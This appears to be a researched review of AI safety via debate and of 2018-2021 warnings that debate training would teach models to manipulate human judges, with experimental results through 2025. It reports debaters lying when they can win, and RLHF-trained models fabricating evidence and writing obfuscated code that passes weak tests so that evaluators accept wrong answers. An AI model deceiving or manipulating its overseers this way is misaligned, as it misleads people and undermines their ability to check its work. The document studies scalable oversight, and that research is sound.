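# Early arguments that AI debate would train manipulation of human judges, 2018 to 2021

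## How debate training works and what would test a warning about it

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever the judge picks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published the idea in May 2018. They hoped that false answers would be easier to attack than to defend, so that systems trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

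The proposers also listed ways debate could fail, and over the next three years both they and their critics added to the list. Many of the worries concern manipulation, in which a debater wins by methods that would work just as well for a false answer as for a true one. If such methods exist and win debates, training may well produce debaters that use them. To judge how serious that is, readers need to know something about the rules and about what would count as evidence against a warning.

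### Why direct feedback fails

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a language model helpful. People compare or score the model's outputs, and developers train it to produce more of what scored well. The method assumes that people can tell good output from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by how far that assumption holds. A person can do some tasks, so a system can learn them by copying the person. A person cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them. The assumption holds least for tasks where an answer looks fine but has a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement, gave as examples an agent working in computer security and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

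Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explained in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, their feedback trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The problem of manipulation therefore predates debate, which was an attempt to fix it.

Debate training adds a second system to look for flaws in the first system's answer. Irving explained the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview. People can judge some answers they couldn't produce themselves, just as Irving said he can recognize a graceful flip although he is bad at gymnastics. Other answers look plausible until someone points out the flaw, and sometimes a listener needs to hear a reply to the criticism before judging whether it holds. If the two systems go back and forth long enough, they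 should reach a point that the listener can settle unaided.

### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the same question, such as "Should we interview Eve?", with Eve's résumé and links to her past work attached. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge then reviews the question, the answers and the whole exchange, and names a winner. The judge's instruction is simple, for instance to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

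The system trains by self-play, competing against copies of itself as AlphaZero did when it learned Go, chess and shogi. Both sides improve at the same pace, so they stay about equally strong. This matters because, as Irving and colleagues noted, a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. To save human time, they proposed that people judge only some of the debates and that a model trained to predict human verdicts judge the rest.

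After training, nobody has to run the debate. The system gives its opening answer to a question and stops. The user therefore gets the kind of answer that won debates during training, but with no opponent to object to it. Any weakness in the judge during training carries over into these answers.

### Alaska or Bali

The paper's example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate should not end just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt certain of Bali after the opening answers and equally certain of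 Alaska one statement later.

The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the choice, such as Bali's beaches or how pleasant Alaska is in summer. All the possible points, the replies to them, and the replies to those form a branching tree. The full reason why one destination is best is the entire tree, which is far too large to show anyone. The debate follows one path through the tree, and that path can stand in for the rest because each debater picks its strongest available move at every turn. If Bob had known a better attack on Alaska, he would have used it. Go works similarly. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between two strong players is evidence about what that move is, and an amateur who could never evaluate the moves can count the score at the end.

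The inference holds only if the judge rules correctly at the end of the path. If something other than the merits can sway the judge, the strongest move is the one that sways the judge most, and the path is only weak evidence about the tree.

A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice opens with Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice responds "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Thoughts on AI safety via debate* (2018), a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, called this rule a critical deficiency because it stops a debater who has found a better answer from moving to it. The paper's defence is that the rule works over many rounds of training. Alice can win reliably only by opening with the best destination, so a debater that keeps losing with Alaska has a strong incentive to start with Hawaii next time. That seems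 right for a debater at the end of training, but it leaves largely open how a debater behaves earlier.

In the comments under *AI Safety via Debate*, the LessWrong post that linked to the paper, one reader doubted that a strong Alice would ever bring up passports, because she would know how good the reply was. Irving conceded that the passport example was "overly simple" and suggested thinking about debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments.

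### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues explained debate through complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, but they offered this only as an analogy. In it, the human judge is replaced by a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one system proposes an answer x and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning there is a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further round adds another layer, and with a polynomial number of rounds, perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem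 assumes that the judge never errs, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that H can be chosen to suit the problem. Unlike H, a human judge has moods and prior opinions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption about computing power, with protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even when its own computation is limited.

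### The central claim

"AI safety via debate" (2018) bases its case for debate training on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, the paper argues, one can hope that at every equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing only its own strategy, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can while searching for details the other has missed. The paper also expresses the hope that self-play would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems would be roughly as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

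They wrote that whether the claim is true in a particular setting is an empirical matter, and none of this proved it for people. OpenAI also acknowledged that humans might be poor judges, either because they are not smart enough to settle even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe what they want to believe. It treated most of these doubts as questions to investigate.

Debaters in this game choose what to argue and may both give the same answer, unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, where somebody has to take the weaker side. Irving and colleagues considered this grounds for optimism, because no role in the game exists to fool the judge. But Worley saw no compelling argument that a judge could reliably punish lying. His doubt was reasonable, because the rules reward deception whenever it works, even though they do not require it. Irving and colleagues also conceded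 that training a system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

In most experiments, the debaters don't choose which answer to defend. The experimenter assigns the correct answer to one, called the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other, called the dishonest debater. The reasoning is that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would adopt it. But the honest side can win on average and still lose on some questions. If it wins on 85% of them, a debater that is free to choose its answer and can recognise the other 15% would do best to lie on only those.

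The paper's one machine experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with an image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to declare its false digit in advance, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Without that declaration it was 74.4%, which is some evidence for making debaters state their answers first. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Because neither debater could fake a pixel and the judge was a program, the experiment is relevant to how debaters select evidence but hardly at all to how they might manipulate people.

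### Consultancy, the usual comparison

High judge accuracy after a debate proves little unless it is compared with the judge's accuracy without the second debater. Michael and colleagues therefore added a comparison condition called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who is assigned the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, with the dishonesty put in deliberately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

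In the 2023 experiment at New York University, people debated hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge short verified quotations. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates on the university's debate team. Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats.

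Debate's lead over consultancy is easy to overrate, because part of it comes from the harm a lone misleading adviser does to judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found debate ahead in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used AI models as judges, but they warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time. A deployed assistant may be right far more often. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19, their accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and rose after debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%.

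*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a stricter comparison called double consultancy. The judge hears an adviser for each answer, but neither adviser rebuts the other, so any remaining advantage for debate must come from refutation, which the central claim depends on. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge AI advice, reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the 2024 paper.

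### What counts as a test

A warning that debate will train manipulation is a testable prediction if it specifies the debaters, the judge, the questions and the result that would count against it. If it omits any of these, its defenders can more easily dismiss a contrary result. A result with GPT-4 as the debater may not hold for a system trained for months to win, and a digit classifier is not an adequate substitute for a tired human judge. The questions need particular care because the experimenter must know the right answer while the judge does not. Michael and colleagues achieved this by using questions about fiction, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with a credence between 45% and 55%.

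One invented example of a warning is that judges who have not read a story will answer questions about it less accurately after a debate between two practised human debaters than after a consultancy with one of them. This prediction can be tested because it specifies the judges, the debaters, the task and the comparison. When people tested it, judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after consultancies, which counts against the prediction.

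A critic in 2018 could have predicted that human judges would give more wrong answers about short stories after language models were trained by self-play to win debates than they did with the same models before training. Nobody could have tested this at the time, because dialogue systems were nowhere near able to sustain an argument. But the prediction would have been testable once models improved, since it would be refuted if judges gave no more wrong answers after the training than before.

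No experiment can count for or against the claim that a sufficiently persuasive debater will mislead any judge until someone says how to measure persuasiveness before the debate begins. Without such a measure, a defender of the claim can explain any judge's success by saying the debater was not persuasive enough, and can treat any failure as confirmation. The claim is therefore unfalsifiable as it stands, though it may still be true.

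Irving and colleagues described some failures of debate that observers could detect and one that they might miss. If each new statement still changes which side the judge favors at the very end, debate is failing, and researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. When a question is too hard to answer, a debater may admit ignorance and argue that the ignorance is justified, and observers would notice if it did so constantly. But if a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, and its opponent could not win by pointing that out, observers might never notice.

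### The texts, 2018 to 2021

The arguments appear in papers, interviews and forum posts. LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)*, an index page, supplies the forum dates.

- May 2018: Irving, Christiano and Amodei, *AI safety via debate*, with OpenAI's announcement on 3 May.
- 10 May 2018: Worley's commentary on the paper.
- 6 March 2019: the Future of Life Institute's interview with Irving.
- 26 August 2019: Stuart Armstrong, *Problems with AI debate*.
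- November 2019: Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical model.
- 5 February 2020: Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, on OpenAI's experiments with human debaters in late 2019, including cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question separate copies of its opponent.
- 2 July 2020: Michael Cohen, *The "AI Debate" Debate*.
- 23 December 2020: Beth Barnes, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.
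- 15 January 2021: Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, with critical comments by Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- 27 January 2021: Joe Collman, *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*.
- 8 April 2021: Filan (2021), a podcast interview with Barnes.

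## Rewarding the winning argument instead of the true one

The broadest warning about debate is that it rewards whatever persuades the judge, a concern that doesn't depend on any theory of human psychology. A true and relevant point can persuade the judge, but so can a confident tone, an unrepresentative quotation, or a false claim that the opponent fails to challenge. Training strengthens whichever of these work, so better debaters may also be better manipulators.

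Suppose Alice wins one vacation debate by pointing out a real problem with the traveller's passport, and another by inventing a problem that Bob doesn't question. The training process records both as wins, without marking which one was honest.

Few people would dispute any of this. The disagreement is over how much truth affects verdicts compared with other factors, and whether that changes as debaters improve.

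### The worry in 2018

Irving and colleagues raised the problem themselves, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They wrote that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive, and that their first attempts to remove this uneasy feeling seemed to make the proposal worse. One idea was to reward both debaters when both were honest. But the researchers had no definition of honesty to start from, so the debaters could earn the shared reward by telling lies that fit together. A debater would then lose by exposing the other's lies, instead of gaining as under the zero-sum rule.

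They added that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions too. That is a good reason to compare debate with other training methods instead of with a perfect one, but it doesn't make debate safe.

In his commentary of 10 May 2018, Worley agreed with the proposers that self-play would be a powerful way to improve debaters, but he saw this as part of the problem. He thought adversarial training was likely to produce systems that pursue whatever wins debates, even with human judges. He preferred his own, still unpublished scheme, in which a single system argues for a thesis, then for its opposite, and then for a synthesis that the evidence supports better than either. He openly described this preference as a bias. He named no judge, question or result that would count against his objection, and he passed over the paper's experiments as mostly irrelevant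 to his interests.

Another LessWrong reader, who had played the paper's image-guessing game several times, wrote that month that training AIs to persuade people is dangerous. The reader thought the adversarial format made it somewhat safer, and gave the standard reply that if the two debaters are equally clever, their persuasive powers should cancel out, however great they are, and leave only the advantage of being right.

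### Whether equal skill cancels out

A small invented model shows what this reply assumes. Let *h* be the honest debater's skill at arguing for the true answer, and *d* the dishonest debater's skill at arguing for the false one. Suppose that truth gives the honest side a fixed advantage of 0.5, so that

log-odds of an honest win = 0.5 + (*h* − *d*).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the honest side's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so 0 means an even contest. If *h* equals *d*, the honest side wins 62% of the time, whether both debaters are clumsy or both are superhumanly persuasive. This is the result promised in the reply. If the dishonest side is 0.8 ahead in skill, the log-odds fall to −0.3 and the honest side wins only 43% of the time.

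Even in self-play, where the same network plays both sides, training can raise *h* and *d* at different rates because they are different abilities. If each round of training adds 0.1 to *h* and 0.2 to *d*, the honest side loses its lead after five rounds and wins 43% of debates after eight. With the rates reversed, it wins 79% after eight. The dispute is therefore about which side gains more from skill.

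Practice could help either the liar or the honest debater more. It might favor the liar, who can invent whatever suits the judge, while an honest debater has to work with the facts. But the liar also has to keep its inventions consistent, and a more skilled opponent is more likely to find the contradictions.

Cancellation can fail even when the skills are equal. Tricks that help both sides equally on average may still decide individual debates more or less at random. If they make verdicts twice as noisy, the 0.5 advantage counts for half as much, and the honest side wins 56% of the time instead of 62%. Irving and colleagues discussed a related problem. A Go player who is behind will start a risky fight, because losing by a wide margin is no worse than losing by a narrow one. A losing debater has the same incentive, and misleading the judge is one way to gamble. They suggested that judges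 could award a score instead of a simple win, which would penalize gambles that worsen the expected result.

They also described how training might destroy the skill that cancellation depends on. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies, but once neither lies, they forget how to point lies out. Then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Keeping older versions of the debaters as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but they warned that it isn't guaranteed to.

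Another of their proposals would lower *d* directly by letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers its network computes while preparing a statement. They thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute. Worley was sceptical of debate as a whole but excited by this idea.

### Equal skill in the digit experiment

The 2018 paper's experiment with handwritten digits comes close to a pure case of equal skill. Neither debater was trained; before each move, a search program ran 10,000 trial continuations and checked how the judge would rule on them. Both sides had full access to the judge and could look for pixels that would mislead it or inform it.

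The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Debate with a declared lie raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues made the test hard for the honest side by playing a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counting the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

When the dishonest side did not have to declare a digit, it won whenever the judge guessed wrong. Under this rule, the judge's accuracy with four pixels averaged only 59.7%. The order of play also mattered, because the second player made the last move.

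| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins, lie not declared | Honest wins, lie declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | dishonest | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | dishonest | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Advocates of debate can find considerable support in these figures. Both sides optimised to win over a weak judge, regardless of the truth, and the judge still did much better than it did on random pixels. Declaring the lie also helps the honest side, which can then choose pixels that distinguish that false digit from the true one.

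But the benefit of debate depended heavily on the rules, even when the debaters were equally skilled. With four pixels, no declaration and the honest side moving first, the judge was right 51.0% of the time, hardly better than its 48.2% on random pixels.

A critic can also point to which errors remained. On random pixels, the judge's mistakes were scattered fairly widely over the digits. In debates with a declared lie, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white, but the rules didn't allow it. So the search left fewer errors overall and concentrated them where the honest debater couldn't reply. Changing the rule might well fix this case, but in a debate in ordinary language, nobody may know which rule to change.

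### A prediction about better debaters

The warning can be tested if it is read as a claim that judge accuracy falls as debaters get better at winning. Researchers need a series of debaters of increasing strength, a fixed judge, and questions with known answers. They rank the debaters by win rate against one another, then have each one debate a copy of itself and record how often the judge is right. Accuracy should stay flat if the two sides' persuasive skill cancels out, and rise if skill helps the honest side more.

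In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues measured this trend without training debaters on verdicts. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. In some cases, another model also criticised the draft so the debater could revise it. They applied these methods to four language models to get 20 debaters of different strengths.

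The task was the same as in the New York University experiment, again with verified quotations. The debaters played a tournament on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. They gave each debater one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The gap between the two corresponds to the whole expression 0.5 + (*h* − *d*) in the model above. A log-odds of 0.5 is about 87 Elo points.

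Debaters arguing for the right answer had an advantage, which grew as debaters became more persuasive. Judge accuracy on a separate set of 400 questions rose too. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges reached 76%, compared with 48% when they had only the question and the two answers. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. These results count against the prediction that judges would become less accurate as debaters became more persuasive, although the trend was measured only with model judges, because the human judges saw only debates between strong debaters.

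The trend may not hold if debaters are trained hard to win. The debaters in the study were commercial models whose developers had already trained them with human feedback, which tends to make models honest. The models often conceded when Khan and colleagues told them to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers adjusted the prompts to reduce this. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from that earlier training. A debater rewarded only for winning might stop conceding when assigned a wrong answer.

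The model judges also favoured long arguments, even when they were worse. Padding can help either answer, and the researchers knew to look for it, so they discarded any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Judge accuracy fell when debaters could not use quotations, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. When debaters could use only quotations, with no argument of their own, accuracy was higher than in the normal format, so in these experiments free prose helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

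### A weaker trend on other tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* looked for the same trend on a wider range of questions and found much less of it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They compared five debaters by sampling 512 pairings, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. The debaters gave only opening arguments, so neither side could rebut the other.

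Every debater did better when it was assigned the correct answer. Stronger debaters brought slightly higher judge accuracy on tasks where the judge could not see the source text, but there was no clear trend on tasks where the judge and debaters saw the same material. Picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues considered a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. This result fits the cancellation reply, in which both sides become more persuasive and the judge is no better informed, rather than the decline in accuracy that the warning predicts.

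They also sorted their debates by whether a debater was defending the answer it would have given by itself. This is closer to the original proposal, in which debaters choose their answers. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden source text, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the image questions. Judges noticed the model's wrong answers far more often when an opponent argued against it than when it advised them alone, but they also believed its right answers somewhat less often. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser, because the adviser was usually right. An opponent protects the judge against a mistaken or dishonest model, but when the model is rarely wrong, adding an opponent can cause more errors than it prevents.

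### Training debaters on the verdict alone

Choosing the best of several arguments is a weak substitute for training, which can change how a model argues. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first taught a small Llama 3 model, with eight billion parameters, the format using transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had it debate copies of itself on 1,252 questions about short stories.

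At each of the trained debater's turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate to its end from each. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human judgments, rated its confidence in each side. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater across the debates that continued from the speech, regardless of which answer was correct. A variant of direct preference optimization then trained the model to be more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech.

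The reward in this training depended only on the verdict, which is the situation the warning describes. The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this stage of training and 67% by the end. Judge accuracy also rose, by four percentage points on 433 test questions. The result was new, since Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt to train debaters had produced no significant gain, but it is a small gain on one task.

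Training led the debaters to quote 96% more words from the story, which gave the judge more of it to go on. The researchers also tested the debaters with a second judge, an unmodified GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so the debaters had not just learned to exploit quirks of the judge used in training. For models trained as lone consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The fully trained consultant also quoted 70% less than at the start, although the 70% figure was very uncertain. The comparison is good evidence that an opponent changes what training rewards, but it doesn't rule out tricks that work on both judges, which were OpenAI models of the same generation.

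The improvement seems to have come mostly from judges seeing evidence for both answers. It did not come from refuting lies, as the proposers of debate had hoped it would. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right after 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, which allow no rebuttal. Judges also did as well after single-turn debates, where no reply was possible, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the debaters were not meaningfully refuting each other or the judge was not benefiting when they did.

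### Training on approval with no opponent

If an opponent keeps persuasion in check, training for approval without one should produce worse results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training without an opponent in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators. One of their models chose an answer to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for that answer, and another wrote short programs.

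The question-answering model was trained in two ways, once with rewards from a model that imitated human judgments of such arguments and once with rewards from a model based on votes at ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the simple checks that evaluators wrote themselves. None of the rewards was meant to encourage deception.

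Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. After training, people approved of the output more often, but it was hardly more correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
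|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators still used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they had not become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments for wrong answers consistent, whereas the earlier model had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause.

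The warning describes this result well, but it did not come from debate. This experiment and the one that found a four-point gain from debate training drew questions from the same collection, but they differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference in results to the presence of an opponent. Wen's evaluators were people who could read the passage but had little time, while the judge in the debate training was a model that could not read it.

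Comparisons between debate and consultancy are safer within a single experiment. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, the reverse of the trend in debate. Arnesen and colleagues found no relation between a consultant's skill and the judge's accuracy. They thought Khan and colleagues' judge had been too ready to agree with whoever was speaking, since it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, and they had trained their own judge not to do this. A less gullible judge may therefore prevent some of the harm even without an opponent, although more skilled consultants did not make the judge more accurate in either experiment.

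### The form of the argument that survives

These results count against the claim that rewarding debaters for the judge's verdict is enough to make judges less accurate. Arnesen's group rewarded only the verdict, and judges became more accurate. The argument works only if skill helps the false side more than the true side, and in the 2024 debate experiments skill either helped the true side or made little difference.

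The four experiments do not rule out a narrower form of the warning, that much stronger debaters, trained for much longer, might find ways to win that these models could not. All four used models from 2023 and 2024, and none had people judge a series of debaters that got better at winning. They also used questions with known answers, while some critics expected the failure to appear only on questions whose answers nobody can check. The narrower warning cannot be tested until someone specifies how strong the debaters would have to be.

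When someone raised this worry with Julian Michael after a talk in October 2024, he called it a common concern and answered that one has to rely on the other debater to point out lies and manipulation (Michael 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*). He added that judges could refuse to accept arguments from debaters who were not clearly acting in good faith, and that the opponent could help enforce this rule. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on refutation, and his experiment with Arnesen had found little sign that refutation affected the judge's decisions.

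The experiments also don't show how a trained debater behaves after debate training ends. Persuasive skill can cancel out only while two debaters face each other, and the finished system answers alone. A system that has practised defending both true and false answers may keep the ability to defend either, though the hope is that it will no longer choose false ones. In the training experiment, the researchers assigned the answers, so the four-point gain shows that judges did better, not that the model would choose true answers more often. Michael made the same distinction in his talk, saying that researchers had shown debate can make the supervisor more accurate but want to train the models themselves to be more accurate.

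Researchers could test this part of the warning fairly simply. They could let a model choose its own answers and have people question it without an opposing debater, both before and after debate training. If the model gave more wrong answers after training, or if people accepted its wrong answers more often, debate training would have made it a better manipulator even though judges had become more accurate during the debates. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for their tests with a lone adviser, so their figures cannot show how this test would turn out.

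## Judges who favour what they already believe

If the judge already believes the false answer, the debater defending it starts with an advantage, even if both debaters are equally skilled. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 under the question "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" They imagined a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, and asked whether any argument from Bob could change the judge's mind.

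The format makes it even harder for the debater who is right, because a debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Suppose the question is whether a goldfish can learn to come for food, and the judge believes that goldfish forget everything within seconds. Alice answers no. Bob answers yes and cites experiments in which goldfish learned when to expect a meal. Alice knows the experiments are sound, but the judge thinks they must be flawed, because a fish couldn't remember the lesson. Bob has to spend his remaining statements defending the experiments, and he may run out before he reaches anything the judge accepts.

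Debaters choose their own answers, so if both expect the judge to keep believing a myth, each does best to give the myth as its answer, and neither argues for the truth. Training would then teach the system to repeat what its judges already believe.

### Belief bias

Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Syllogisms show it most clearly:

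- All cats need water. Tigers need water. Therefore tigers are cats.
- All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales can walk.

The first argument is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Replacing tigers with oak trees makes the flaw obvious. The second is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, but one premise and the conclusion are false. A person with belief bias tends to accept the first argument and reject the second, even when told to judge only whether the conclusion follows.

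A judge can have a prior belief and still weigh evidence correctly. She is biased if she discounts evidence because it contradicts that belief. Suppose two judges both think the false answer is four times as likely as the true one, and the debate then produces evidence that favours the true answer by six to one. The first judge weighs this evidence correctly and ends at six to four for the true answer, or 60%. The second is biased and counts the evidence as only two to one, so she ends at two to four, or 33%, and rules for the debater who is lying.

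Later researchers more often write about confirmation bias, the broader tendency of people to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. Their experiments record judges' verdicts and confidence, so they cannot clearly distinguish a judge who misjudges an argument from one who began with a strong opinion.

### Reducing the bias or feeding it

Irving and colleagues expected good debaters to try to change the judge's bias directly. Bob might warn the judge that the goldfish story is a well-known myth, while Alice might praise the judge's common sense. The researchers thought these tactics would do good if debaters find the bias easier to weaken than to strengthen, and harm if the reverse is true. Their claim doesn't predict which will happen until someone measures which is easier.

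They also drew on the complexity argument, which suggested to them that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited almost entirely by the debaters' own capacity. They thought the real question was whether people are above that level. In a talk at EA Global in London in 2018, Amanda Askell presented a similar idea as the "positive amplification threshold". Under this hypothesis, which she called speculative, people who are rational and good enough will give better feedback to a system that points out their biases, which improves the system further. If people fall below the threshold, the system learns to appeal to their worst natures, and the feedback gets worse with each round.

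The 2018 paper proposed a test in which researchers would choose a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then see how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. With one step, the judge sees only an answer. The second step adds an objection, and the third adds a reply to the objection. If the bias shrank with each step, that would suggest that debate corrects judges, and if it grew, that debate reinforces their prejudices. The test did not need advanced AI, because people could play the debaters.

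Askell described human-only debates. In one, two people looked at a picture of a dog, one lied about it, and a judge who saw a blank screen had to decide whom to believe. In another, two people who understood quantum computing argued over an algorithm in front of a judge who did not. She wanted test questions to have a checkable answer, a plausible wrong answer and debaters who knew more than the judge. She listed questions on which judges were biased as desirable but less essential. Irving and Askell developed the case for such research in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). *Confirmation bias* cites that paper on the uncertainty that human biases create for debate.

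These early demonstrations could show little about belief bias. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult in informal games where the judge decided whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, but few judges have a strong opinion about a picture they haven't seen.

### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, then heard either two copies of GPT-4o debate the claim or one copy argue for an assigned side. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. After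 excluding poor-quality work, the researchers had 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Accuracy rose by about seven points after debate in both groups. The paper's abstract instead reports debate's margins over consultancy, which were 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Most of the difference between the two margins comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The margin for sceptics was not statistically significant.

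The two groups also began with almost the same accuracy. A sceptic may be right about a claim that a mainstream judge gets wrong, so comparing the groups is a weak test of what happens when a judge believes a falsehood. The sessions where judges began with a wrong answer are a better test.

When a lone adviser argued for the correct answer to a judge who had started with the wrong one, the judge switched in 74.7% of 83 sessions. A lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer also talked judges out of the right one in about half of 140 sessions. Both kinds of switch were less common in debate, where somebody defended each answer. Among mainstream judges, the published percentages imply that about 43% of those who began wrong ended right, while 13% of those who began right ended wrong.

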